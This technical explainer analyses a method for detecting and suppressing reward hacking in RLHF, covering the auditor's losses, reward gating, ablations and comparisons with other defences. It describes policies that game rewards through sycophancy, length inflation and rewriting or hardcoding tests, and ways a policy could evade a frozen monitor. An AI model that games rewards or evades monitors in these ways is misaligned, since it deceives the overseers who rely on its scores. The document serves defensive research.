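Most of the improvement comes from $G$. Adding the preference direction brought only another 0.04 (the paper's text gives 0.05, perhaps from unrounded figures). Beigi and colleagues also tested the direction separately by reversing it. It is plausible that $G$ does so well alone with hackers of seven or eight billion parameters, because when a model of that size outscores an answer that people chose, cheating is a likely explanation. A more capable hacker would more often write answers that are better than the ones people chose, and $C$ would then have to contribute more.

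The most encouraging result in the table is that labels from the exploit score did at least as well as verified labels. Verified labels depend on a task-specific check of whether a response really was an exploit, which a developer lacks for a new kind of exploit. The exploit score needs no such check. Its lead of 0.02 is too small to mean much, and could arise even if its labels are no better, because the score uses the same activations that the auditor uses, which may make its labels easier for the auditor to learn.

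### The cross-entropy loss

With the examples chosen, the auditor minimises the sum of two losses,

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}} + \lambda_C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}.$$

The first is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier with two classes. The second is a supervised contrastive loss, and $\lambda_C$, which Beigi and colleagues set to 0.1, is its weight. The cross-entropy loss is

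$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{+}\big[\log A(h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{-}\big[\log\big(1 - A(h)\big)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the reward model's activation vector for a response, $A(h)$ is the auditor's probability that the response is genuine, and $\mathbb{E}_{+}$ and $\mathbb{E}_{-}$ are averages over genuine examples and exploits, respectively. A genuine response rated 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while an exploit with the same rating adds about 2.3, because the loss penalizes confident errors heavily.

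Cross-entropy loss trains the auditor to be well calibrated, which means that its outputs match the real frequencies. If 70% of the examples with a certain pattern of activations are genuine and 30% are exploits, the loss is lowest when the auditor outputs 0.7 for that pattern. Calibration matters more here than in many detection tasks because stage 2 multiplies the reward by a power of the auditor's output instead of comparing the output with a threshold.

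The calibration holds only for the training mixture, in which genuine responses and exploits have equal total weight because the formula averages over each class separately. If exploits make up 10% of what the policy writes in stage 2, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of 0.9 that the response is genuine, and an output of 0.21 to about 0.7. So while exploits are rare, even a perfectly trained auditor will underestimate the probability that a response is genuine.

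### The contrastive loss

Cross-entropy checks each response separately. A contrastive loss works on the relations between responses: it moves responses of the same class closer together in the auditor's internal space and moves the two classes apart. Beigi and colleagues expect the resulting clusters to make the auditor more robust as the hacker changes strategy. The supervised version of the loss comes from image recognition, where Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced it as a replacement for cross-entropy. For a batch of labelled responses it is

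$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}} = \sum_{i} \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

The index $i$ runs over the responses in the batch, and the current response $i$ is called the anchor. $P(i)$ is the set of all other responses in the batch with the same label as the anchor, and $|P(i)|$ is the size of that set. The index $a$ runs over every response except the anchor. Each $z$ is a response's representation in the auditor's second-to-last layer, rescaled to length one. The product $z_i \cdot z_p$ is therefore the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.1 here, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between near and far representations.

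The fraction inside the logarithm compares the anchor's similarity to one response of its own class with its similarity to everything in the batch. For example, a genuine anchor could be at 0 degrees, another genuine response at 20 degrees, and exploits at 90 and 110 degrees.

| Response | Angle from anchor | $\exp(\cos/0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 20° | 12,050 |
| First exploit | 90° | 1 |
| Second exploit | 110° | 0.03 |
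| Second exploit after moving | 30° | 5,770 |

In the original arrangement, the fraction is 12,050 divided by about 12,051, and the loss for this anchor is about 0.0001, so there is almost nothing left to learn. If the second exploit moves from 110 to 30 degrees, it sits close to the genuine responses. The denominator then grows to about 17,820, the fraction falls to 0.68, and the loss rises to 0.39.

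The exponential also determines which examples the auditor learns most from. Khosla and colleagues showed from the gradient of the loss that each response from the other class has a weight equal to its share of the denominator. The second exploit's share is about three millionths at 110 degrees and about a third at 30 degrees. The loss therefore gives the most weight to the hardest examples in a batch, which Khosla and colleagues present as an advantage over older methods that needed a separate procedure to find them. In reward auditing, the replay buffer already supplies exploits that the auditor misses, so the two mechanisms reinforce each other. But a good answer that the filter has wrongly labelled an exploit also gets a large weight, because it sits among the genuine responses like a hard example.

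Beigi and colleagues put the average over $P(i)$ outside the logarithm. The loss can also be written with the average inside, but Khosla and colleagues found that this version did worse on ImageNet, a standard image classification test. It reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with 78.7% when the average was outside.

### Keeping the classes balanced

A contrastive loss with only two classes can work poorly when one class is much rarer than the other. Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Tale of Two Classes* by training image encoders on pairs of categories such as bees and wasps. With the supervised contrastive loss, accuracy was over 90% when the classes were the same size, but fell to between 50% and 60% when one class made up only 5% or 1% of the data. Guessing would give 50%. The encoder had placed nearly all images in one small region of the embedding space.

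The formula helps explain this outcome. In a batch of 100 responses, the auditor could give every response the same representation or, at the other extreme, place the two classes at opposite points. With 50 exploits in the batch, separating the classes lowers the average loss per response by 0.70. The reduction is 0.21 with five exploits and only about 0.01 with one. When exploits are rare, the auditor can therefore get close to the loss of full separation by giving every response the same representation.

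For the auditor, the danger is greatest early in stage 1, when the hacker produces few exploits and the filter discards most of its output. The equal weighting in the cross-entropy term doesn't help, because the contrastive term depends on the composition of each batch. A developer has to include enough exploits in the batches, and the replay buffer makes this easier. Mildenberger and colleagues also propose changes to the loss, which improved accuracy by up to 35% over the standard version. One change clusters only the rarer class by label and leaves the common class spread out. This might suit reward auditing well, because Beigi and colleagues' loss pulls together good answers to different prompts, which have little reason to resemble each other.

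### Why the auditor needs both losses

*Supervised Contrastive Learning for Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning* (2020) had already combined the two losses in language modelling, adding a supervised contrastive term to cross-entropy for classifying sentences and sentence pairs. Beigi and colleagues tested what each part of the auditor's training contributes by removing parts while keeping the exploit examples the same. The last three columns of the table below give the results after policy training with each auditor, and lower is better.

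| Auditor | Average AUC | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.76 | 40.6% | 181 | 26.2% |
| Contrastive loss alone | 0.73 | 44.2% | 204 | 34.8% |
| Both | 0.82 | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |
| Both, without projection head | 0.72 | 45.5% | 220 | 37.9% |
| Frozen representation | 0.70 | 47.8% | 238 | 42.6% |

Training with cross-entropy alone produces a usable auditor, so the reward model's activations contain information about exploits that is missing from its score. Adding the contrastive loss raises the AUC by about the same amount for all three exploits. Its effect on the policy is largest for code, where it cuts the gaming rate by nearly a third.

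Beigi and colleagues attribute the weakness of contrastive loss alone to poor calibration, since it separates the classes but doesn't produce a trustworthy probability for the gate. The formula supports this explanation because it contains only the angles between representations. Swapping the labels "genuine" and "exploit" throughout the batch leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing in it determines which cluster should get a high probability. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes the same gap and adds a separate classifier to predict labels. Khosla and colleagues likewise train a linear classifier with cross-entropy after contrastive training.

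Calibration can't be the whole explanation, because the contrastive auditor's lower AUC of 0.73 means that it also ranked responses less well. AUC measures only ranking, so a badly calibrated auditor can still have a perfect AUC. For example, an auditor that gave every genuine response 0.55 and every exploit 0.45 would have an AUC of 1, even though squaring those scores would leave exploits with about 20% of their reward and genuine responses with about 30%.

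Varying the temperature and the weight of the contrastive term gives better evidence for the calibration argument. Each pair of columns below changes one setting and keeps the other at 0.10.

| Value | AUC, by temperature | Code gaming, by temperature | AUC, by weight | Code gaming, by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.76 | 26.2% |
| 0.03 | 0.74 | 33.1% | 0.79 | 22.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 27.4% | 0.80 | 21.0% |
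| 0.10 | 0.82 | 18.4% | 0.82 | 18.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.81 | 20.1% | 0.81 | 19.4% |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 23.5% | 0.79 | 23.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 35.0% | 0.75 | 33.8% |

An auditor with a contrastive weight of 0.5 ranks responses almost as well as one with no contrastive term, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.76. But the policy trained with it games 33.8% of code problems, compared with 26.2% for the policy trained with the other auditor. This would make sense if a heavy contrastive term distorted the auditor's probabilities while barely changing its ranking. Beigi and colleagues give the same explanation, but they don't report a direct measure of calibration, which would be easy to compute from the auditor's outputs on labelled responses.

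Both settings work best between about 0.1 and 0.2. The earlier example helps explain why performance falls when the temperature is outside that range. At a temperature of 0.5, the two exploits at 90 and 110 degrees together have 19% of the weight, compared with less than 0.01% at 0.1, so part of the training still goes toward responses the auditor has already separated. At 0.03, the exploit at 30 degrees adds only 0.08 to the loss, compared with 0.39 at 0.1, because being ten degrees further from the anchor than the genuine response is already enough to keep the loss small. Khosla and colleagues also used 0.1 and found that extremely low temperatures made training numerically unstable.

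Copying the weight is riskier. As written, the contrastive loss is a sum over the batch while cross-entropy is an average, so the right weight would change with the batch size. Many implementations average both, which removes the problem.

The two remaining rows of the first table concern the auditor's architecture. A projection head is a small extra network between a model's features and the contrastive loss. Khosla and colleagues use one during training and then discard it, so the classifier works on the features before the projection. Beigi and colleagues' auditor did worse without a projection head than with no contrastive loss at all. A plausible reason is that the contrastive loss then directly changes the features that the probability depends on, and removes differences between responses that cross-entropy could have used.

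Freezing the auditor's representation hurt most. The AUC was still 0.70, so a fair amount of the information is available in the unprocessed activations, but the gaming rate more than doubled. Beigi and colleagues explain that the signal for code gaming is the least linearly separable of the three, meaning that no simple weighted sum of the activations picks it out. Code gaming also needed the largest auditor, which fits this explanation. That auditor has 50 million parameters, equivalent to only about three layers, since a layer connecting 4,096 inputs to 4,096 units has about 17 million weights.

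## Gating the reward and what it achieved

Stage 2 of Adversarial Reward Auditing is an ordinary PPO run with one change to the reward. For each response, the policy receives the gated reward, in which a power of the auditor's probability $A$ scales the proxy reward $r$,

$$R_{\mathrm{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\cdot A(h_{x,y})^{\gamma},$$

minus the usual KL penalty. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how severe the gate is. At zero the factor is always 1, and the run is plain PPO. Beigi and colleagues used 2 for sycophancy and length bias and 3 for code gaming.

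They measured the effect on genuine responses and exploits that all had high proxy rewards (above 0.85 in the first version of the test). The genuine responses averaged 0.91 and the exploits 0.89, so the reward model barely separated them. The auditor gave them average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, a typical genuine response earns $0.91 \times 0.89^2 \approx 0.72$ and a typical exploit $0.89 \times 0.21^2 \approx 0.04$, which widens the gap from 0.02 to 0.68.

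Beigi and colleagues also report that genuine responses kept 79–82% of their proxy reward after gating, while exploits kept 5–7%. Squaring the average probabilities gives 79% and 4%. The exploits probably keep more than 4% because their probabilities vary, which makes the average of the squares larger than the square of the average. If half the exploits had a probability of 0.05 and half had 0.37, the average would still be 0.21, but the exploits would keep 7% of their reward overall and the second half would keep 14%. Some cases in policy training will probably also be less clear-cut than these, since the auditor's AUC is only about 0.8.

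The gate can discourage an exploit without giving it a negative reward, because PPO compares each response with an average. Suppose the policy writes three honest answers with proxy rewards of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, and an exploit with 0.9. Under plain PPO the average is 0.725, so the update makes the exploit more likely and all three honest answers less likely. If the auditor's probabilities match the averages above, the gated rewards are 0.48, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.04. The average falls to about 0.41 and only the exploit is below it, so the update makes the exploit less likely.

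This stops working when nearly every response is an exploit, because then they all receive almost no reward and none of them falls far below the average. That is one reason to give caught exploits a penalty instead of zero reward, as *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) recommends.

### Why the auditor stays frozen

Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor in stage 2 for two reasons. A fixed auditor gives the policy a stable reward to learn from. They also argue that an auditor trained against a hacker with an explicit incentive to evade it will withstand ordinary policy training, which they describe as a milder pressure.

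The second reason is an assumption, and the formula gives some grounds for doubting it. The policy's objective has no separate evasion term, but the gate still rewards evasion. With $\gamma = 2$, an exploit that raises its probability from 0.21 to 0.42 receives four times the reward. The hacker also trained against an auditor that kept adapting, but the policy's auditor is frozen, so any exploit the policy finds that the auditor misses will continue to be rewarded for the rest of the run.

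The gate also rewards good answers, which may be why the hacker trained on the gated reward produced relatively few exploits. The policy's learning rate is half the hacker's, so the policy finds weaknesses more slowly.

The training curves in the first version are the best evidence that the assumption held, at least for runs of that length; a longer run would be a harder test. The curves compare the proxy reward with a "gold" measure for each task: factual accuracy as judged by GPT-4, overlap with a reference summary, or success on hidden tests. Under plain PPO, the gold measure began to diverge from the proxy reward at around step 1,000 for code, 3,500 for length and 4,000 for sycophancy, and then declined. With the gate, the two stayed much closer together throughout. A developer could track the auditor's average probability alongside an independent measure of quality. If the probability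 rose while quality stayed flat, that would suggest the policy had started to exploit the auditor.

### When the reward is negative

The formula works as intended only if the proxy reward is positive. If a bad response has a reward of −1 and the auditor gives it a 0.2 probability of being genuine, then with $\gamma = 2$ its gated reward is $-1 \times 0.04 = -0.04$. Flagging it as an exploit therefore raises its reward by 0.96. An equally bad response that the auditor considers genuine, with a probability of 0.9, gets −0.81. The policy would then gain by making its bad responses look more like exploits. Beigi and colleagues don't discuss this case or say how they scaled their rewards.

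The sign of a reward model's score carries no information by itself because only differences between scores matter, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With the gate, however, adding a constant to every score can change which response wins. Suppose a genuine response scores 2 with a probability of 0.9 and an exploit scores 3 with a probability of 0.2. The gated rewards are 1.62 and 0.12, so the genuine response wins. If we subtract 5 from both scores, the reward model fits the annotators' preferences equally well, but the gated rewards become −2.43 and −0.08, so the exploit wins.

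The average scores of about 0.9 suggest that Beigi and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1, in which case the problem never arose in their experiments, but it could easily arise in a copy of the method that scales rewards differently. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare several common ways of rescaling rewards in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. One subtracts the running mean and divides by the standard deviation, which would put roughly half of all responses below zero. Another rescales between the lowest and highest scores seen so far. A third, which they recommend, subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt and applies the sigmoid function $\sigma$, the S-shaped curve that also converts score differences into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. The second and third keep the reward between 0 and 1, so they are safe to use before a gate.

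Other systems that multiply rewards avoid negative values. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) scales the reward down for long answers after passing the reward model's score through a sigmoid, though the stated reason for the sigmoid is training stability. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a verifier's reward of 0 or 1 by a factor that depends on how human the response looks. It shows that the factor must not be negative on average, because the policy would then lose reward by being correct more often.

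With a positive scale, the gate makes the policy better off giving a poor but honest answer than cheating and being caught. For example, an honest answer with a reward of 0.2 and a probability of 0.9 keeps 0.16, about four times as much as the typical caught exploit.

### The experiment

Beigi and colleagues tested the gate on all three base models and all three exploits. For each task, they measured usefulness as well as hacking.

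- **Sycophancy.** The reward model learned from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons between assistant answers, released by Anthropic. The test, SycophancyEval, checks whether a model keeps to a correct answer when the user disagrees. The measure of usefulness is a helpfulness score that the paper doesn't define.
- **Length bias.** The measure of usefulness is ROUGE-L, which captures how much of a reference summary's wording a response reproduces in the same order.
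- **Code gaming.** GPT-4 classified each solution as gaming or not, and hidden tests gave Pass@1, the share of problems solved at the first attempt. The paper leaves out the source of the code dataset.

GPT-4o also compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, which gives a win rate for every task.

Most of the competing methods are fixed defences. One is a KL penalty. ODIN trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one that is meant to ignore it, and uses only the second during policy training. InfoRM is the reward model with a compressed internal space, which should discard features that are irrelevant to quality. The ensemble averages the scores of several independently trained reward models. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were these:

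| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length | ROUGE-L | Code gaming | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 22.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Plain PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 24.1 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 23.5 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 24.3 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 23.9 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
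| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 23.6 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Gated reward | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 25.0 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

### What the gate prevented

The gate removed over 90% of the increase in sycophancy and length that plain PPO caused, and 73% of the increase in code gaming. The best fixed defence for each task removed 71% of the increase for sycophancy, 75% for length and 39% for code gaming. Retraining the reward model on exploits worked somewhat better than the fixed defences but less well than the gate.

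The fixed defences lost much of PPO's gain in helpfulness while reducing sycophancy. InfoRM, the best of them on this measure, lost about 40% of that gain, while the gate lost only 2%. This fits the argument that fixed defences suppress earned and unearned scores alike. A baseline in the first version of the paper is an even clearer example. It drops any response whose reward is more than two standard deviations above the mean. On Llama-2-7B this left sycophancy at 55.1% and removed about three quarters of the gain in helpfulness, so the highest-scoring responses must have included many of the most useful ones.

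On code, the gate cut gaming by 38.5 percentage points compared with plain PPO, but Pass@1 rose by only 1.3 points. If gamed solutions never pass the hidden tests, the share of solutions that neither cheated nor worked rose from about 6% to about 43%. Honest failures therefore seem to have replaced most of the cheating, although Beigi and colleagues say that suppressing exploits redirects training towards real problem-solving. This is still a considerable improvement for developers, because ordinary tests expose honest failures, while hardcoded answers can go unnoticed.

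Even with the gate, sycophancy and length ended somewhat above the starting model's levels, and code gaming rose from 3.8% to 18.4%. The other two base models showed the same pattern. The exploit score misses flaws that annotators themselves favour, which may explain some of the remaining sycophancy.

In all nine combinations of model and task, the gated policy had the lowest hacking measure of any trained model and the highest win rate. On Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, sycophancy fell from 66.2% to 35.1% and code gaming from 55.2% to 16.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gated policy's win rates against the starting model were 65–72%, compared with 56–62% for plain PPO. The win rate on the length task is perhaps the most convincing, because GPT-4o chose the gated policy's short answers more often even though language models acting as judges tend to favour long ones.

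The evaluation depends heavily on such judges. GPT-4 labels which solutions count as gaming, and neither version of the results includes human ratings of the trained policies. GPT-4 labelled only 3.8% of the starting model's solutions as gaming, so it probably mislabels few legitimate solutions, but that figure doesn't measure how many gamed solutions it misses. If the gated policy had learned subtler ways of gaming the tests, both the auditor and GPT-4 might have missed them. Pass@1 is a partial safeguard because it depends on running the code.

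### How strong the competition was

A fixed defence can do well in one setting and fail completely in another, so the gate's lead may also depend on the setting. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, ODIN was the best fixed defence against length bias. Fu and colleagues also tested ODIN, training Gemma2-2B with PPO on a different preference dataset. After one epoch, a judge that corrected for length preferred ODIN's policy to the starting model in 0% of comparisons, and the policy's answers had grown to an average of 3,672 tokens, longer than under plain PPO.

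The comparison also leaves out a simple defence that did very well in Fu and colleagues' tests, the sigmoid rescaling described above. A bounded reward limits how much the policy can gain from pushing an already high score higher. Plain PPO ended with a length-corrected win rate of 0.1% against the starting model. The sigmoid raised this to 70.8%, and rescaling between the minimum and maximum reached 67.0%, both without a hacker or an auditor.

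A developer reproducing the gate's results will probably want to rescale the reward before gating it, to avoid negative values, and the rescaling may account for part of any improvement. A fair comparison would use the same rescaled reward with and without the gate. Fu and colleagues' policies mostly failed by becoming repetitive or verbose, so it isn't clear that a bounded reward would do as much against code gaming, where altering the tests can be worthwhile without producing an extreme score.

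The experiment also can't show how the gate would perform on much larger models. The three base models have seven or eight billion parameters, and a more capable policy might find exploits that leave fainter traces in the reward model's activations. Each hacker also trained on a task whose exploit the experimenters had already chosen to measure, so a policy that discovered a fourth exploit could have used it without affecting any of the three hacking measures. The win rate might have reflected such an exploit, but only if GPT-4o detected it. No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026.

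### A similar gate in another system

The closest thing to an independent test comes from Damani and colleagues at MIT, whose system VARL uses a gate of the same form with $\gamma = 1$. Its reward is

$$R = V(y)\cdot D(y),$$

where $V$ is 1 if the response passes the verifier and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is a discriminator's probability that the response came from a set of demonstrations instead of the policy. VARL has no hacker. The discriminator learns from the demonstrations and the policy's own outputs, and it keeps training alongside the policy.

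One experiment deliberately used a verifier that the policy could cheat. In Countdown-Code, the model has to combine a few integers to reach a target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one that should be an unchanged copy of the test. The verifier runs the returned solution against the returned test, so the model can earn full reward by rewriting the test. A hidden copy of the original test shows whether the solution works.

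Damani and colleagues started from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Training on the verifier alone produced a hacking rate above 96% at every KL penalty strength they tried, including zero. Training with VARL produced a hacking rate of 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly matching a policy trained on the hidden test. One in ten demonstrations contained a hack, so a policy that only imitated them would have hacked more often than the VARL policy.

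The same experiment supports multiplying the two signals instead of adding them. If they are added, a policy that can't solve the problem still does better by cheating. Rewriting the test earns 1 from the verifier even if the discriminator gives it a probability of zero, while an honest answer that fails earns at most 1 from the discriminator and usually less. Multiplying the signals reduces the reward for that hack to zero. Damani and colleagues found that multiplying worked much better on Countdown-Code but made little difference when they trained a model to fix bugs in Python programs, where the risk was that it would rewrite a program unnecessarily.

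Adding terms to the reward can also fail in the opposite way. Li and colleagues added a length penalty, and at every penalty weight they tried, the policy quickly learned to write very short answers and performed worse at the task. When the terms are added, a useless answer can earn reward by being short. Similarly, if a developer added the auditor's probability to the reward, the policy could earn reward with bland answers that are plainly genuine but unhelpful. Multiplication prevents this, because a response with a proxy reward near zero gains almost nothing from looking genuine.

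VARL's result shows that a learned gate can stop a very tempting exploit, but it is little evidence that a frozen auditor could. Hacking appeared around step 30 of the VARL run and then fell back to nearly zero, which Damani and colleagues attribute to the discriminator learning to recognise it. A frozen auditor can't adapt this way. The task is also narrow, and a discriminator that reads both files can easily spot a rewritten test file.

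### How severe the gate should be

Beigi and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from 0 to 8. Usefulness was highest at 2 for sycophancy and length bias and at 3 for code gaming. The share of the reward that a response keeps at each setting follows directly from the formula:

| $\gamma$ | Typical genuine response (0.89) | Genuine response the auditor doubts (0.60) | Typical exploit (0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
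| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 89% | 60% | 21% |
| 2 | 79% | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 70% | 22% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 39% | 1.7% | under 0.001% |

Raising the exponent to about 2 mainly reduces the reward for exploits. Beyond that, a typical exploit already earns almost nothing, so a higher exponent mostly reduces the reward for genuine responses, especially those the auditor is unsure about. Beigi and colleagues suggest that code needs a stricter gate because manipulating tests is a more severe form of exploitation. Some gamed solutions may also get middling probabilities. At a probability of 0.4, an exploit keeps 16% of its reward with an exponent of 2 and 6% with an exponent of 3.

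More surprisingly, usefulness rose as the gate became stricter, up to the optimum. In the earlier example with four responses, the exploit raised the average reward above that of all three honest answers, so plain PPO made those answers less likely. With the gate, training on the same four responses made answers like the honest ones more likely. Exploits therefore do harm beyond their own low quality, because they take the learning signal away from better responses.

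Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they multiplied each reward by $1/(1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell})$, where $\ell$ is the length of the response and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the responses sampled for the same prompt. With $\alpha = 0.33$, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, this method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in response length, whereas ordinary training raised it to 90.6 and doubled the length. They suggest that long answers spread the reward over many words that contribute little, so shorter answers give the policy a more concentrated signal. This could explain part of the gate's benefit on the length task, though probably less of it on code.

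An overly strict gate shrinks the rewards of genuine responses, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. At an exponent of 8, the typical genuine response keeps 39% of its reward. This has about the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty by two and a half, so the policy stays closer to the starting model and learns less. A strict gate also lets small differences in the auditor's confidence outweigh large differences in quality. At the same exponent, raising that confidence from 0.85 to 0.95 multiplies the gated reward by 2.4, which is more than the gain from improving an answer's proxy reward from 0.4 to 0.9. Training would then mostly teach the policy to raise the auditor's confidence. Li and colleagues found something comparable with their length factor, where an $\alpha$ of 1.0 made responses much shorter but left only limited gains in performance.

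Choosing $\gamma$ by a sweep requires a trustworthy measure of usefulness, such as hidden tests, which a developer won't always have. Li and colleagues set their $\alpha$ without one. In a short trial phase, they consider a hypothetical response of average length with the highest reward in its group, and choose the largest $\alpha$ at which this response almost never falls below the group's average reward. A developer could set the gate similarly, by choosing the largest $\gamma$ at which a high-scoring response, with the probability the auditor typically gives genuine answers, still earns more than the average. This would limit the damage to good responses only if the auditor's probabilities for them stayed high as the policy changed.

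## Does the auditor recognise exploits or only its own hacker's outputs?

The policy runs show that the auditor's output was useful, but not what the auditor had learned. Its two classes of training examples differ in more ways than intended. The genuine responses come from a dataset and the exploits come from the hacker, so the auditor could learn to recognise whether the hacker wrote a response. The filter selects exploits partly by how poorly they agree with the preference direction, so the auditor could learn to measure that agreement. The exploits are also limited to those a particular hacker found, so the auditor could learn a short list of tricks and miss the rest.

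Any of these shortcuts would give a good AUC on test data built the same way as the training data. In stage 2, however, the auditor judges outputs from a new author, which may find exploits that the hacker missed.

### Recognising the author

In the auditor's training data, authorship predicts the label perfectly. The reward model is a language model, so its activations probably carry information about phrasing, formatting and tone, and a network with 25 to 50 million parameters could easily learn the hacker's habits from them. Using similar prompts for both classes prevents the auditor from relying on topic, but not on authorship. The filter doesn't help either, because it discards the hacker's honest answers instead of moving them to the genuine class, so the auditor never trains on them.

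Researchers in imitation learning have repeatedly run into this problem, because a discriminator trained to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the learner's can use any irrelevant difference between them. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) studied robots that learn to handle objects from camera images. The discriminators associated incidental visual features with the expert, so the resulting reward carried little information about the task.

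*SeMAIL* (2023) reports a similar failure in a simulated running task where the expert and the learner appeared against different video backgrounds. A discriminator that used the whole image gave the learner a probability near zero, so the learner got almost no useful signal. When the discriminator was given only task-relevant information, it gave the learner a probability close to 0.5, and the learner improved. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) adds that the learner also starts to optimise for the irrelevant features, which makes the mismatch worse.

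Beigi and colleagues' main detection test can't rule out that the auditor recognises only its own hacker's style. The test uses 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high proxy rewards. On average, the auditor gives the genuine responses a 0.89 probability of being genuine and the exploits 0.21. But the genuine responses come from the same preference data as the genuine training examples. If the exploits came from the hacker, an auditor that recognised only the hacker's style would do just as well.

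GPT-4 took the same test using the text alone and averaged 0.78 for genuine responses and 0.34 for exploits. It had no training on this hacker, so its gap of 0.44 probably reflects real signs of cheating. The auditor's gap is 0.68. The extra 0.24 may come from the reward model's activations, as Beigi and colleagues intended, or from familiarity with the hacker's writing. Some of it may also arise only because the auditor gives more extreme scores.

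Two results count against the simplest version of the shortcut, in which the auditor just recognises the hacker's writing. First, an auditor trained on randomly chosen hacker outputs should then have done well too, but its AUC was only 0.58. Second, the policy starts as the same model as the hacker, so such an auditor would have rated most of the policy's responses as exploits. At a probability of 0.21 and an exponent of 2, the gate leaves about 4% of the reward, which makes the KL penalty roughly 23 times as strong relative to it. Unless the training code rescaled the rewards, the policy would hardly have changed, but it kept almost all of plain PPO's gain in helpfulness.

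It is harder to rule out a milder version, in which the auditor measures how closely a response resembles the preferred answers in the dataset. Stage 2 would then partly train the policy to imitate answers that people liked, which should reduce hacking and improve quality even if the auditor couldn't recognise an exploit. VARL's discriminator works this way by design, and it was enough to stop nearly all hacking there. On the length task, imitation could also raise the overlap with reference summaries.

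The downstream gains are therefore good evidence that the gate helps, though only weak evidence of why. A developer who only wants a better policy may not care why. The reason matters once the policy can write better answers than the dataset contains, because an auditor that had learned to judge answers by their resemblance to the dataset's would then reduce the reward for the best ones.

The most informative control would test the auditor only on outputs from the same hacker, including both honest answers and exploits. A developer could use hidden tests or known correct answers to verify which are which, then measure the auditor's AUC. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the auditor had learned to recognise the hacker's outputs rather than exploits. A second control would test the auditor on exploits by a different hacker. Beigi and colleagues worked with three base models, so they could feed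 the Qwen hacker's exploits to the reward model whose activations the Llama auditor reads.

An even easier check would be to run the auditor on the starting model's ordinary code solutions, of which GPT-4 classified only 3.8% as gaming. If the auditor gave these solutions a low average probability of being genuine, that would be a clear warning. If any of these checks failed, the developer could add the hacker's verified honest answers to the genuine class, so that authorship no longer predicted the label.

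*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) came closer to such a control. They fine-tuned each of three language models twice, once on ordinary instructions and once on examples of reward hacking, then trained simple classifiers to tell from the internal activations which version was writing. The classifiers' training labels still depend on which version wrote the answer, but both versions share a base model and answer identical prompts. They then applied the resulting monitor to versions it hadn't trained on, fine-tuned on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples, and compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgement of each answer. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught, was between 0.76 and 0.95.

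This test is harder than Beigi and colleagues' 1,000 responses because the answers come from new models. But when most answers are hacks, a monitor can get a high F1 without distinguishing them from other answers. If GPT-4o classified 80% of a model's answers as hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89. The monitor's average probability also rose with the share of hacking examples in the fine-tuning data, so that probability may partly reflect a model's training history. Calculating AUC separately for each fine-tuned model would show whether the monitor can identify individual hacks.

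### Copying the filter

The exploit score that selects the auditor's negative examples favours responses with a large excess reward and poor agreement with the preference direction. The auditor could look accurate just by detecting either property in the reward model's activations. The test with 1,000 responses addresses the excess reward, because genuine responses and exploits had almost equal proxy rewards. An auditor that treated a higher reward as a sign of cheating would have failed it.

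Beigi and colleagues ran a separate test in which they reversed the usual relation between the preference direction and the label, so that better agreement with the direction no longer indicated a genuine response. A direct probe of the direction had an AUC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, while the full auditor reached 0.79. An auditor that had only copied the direction would have scored about as badly as the probe.

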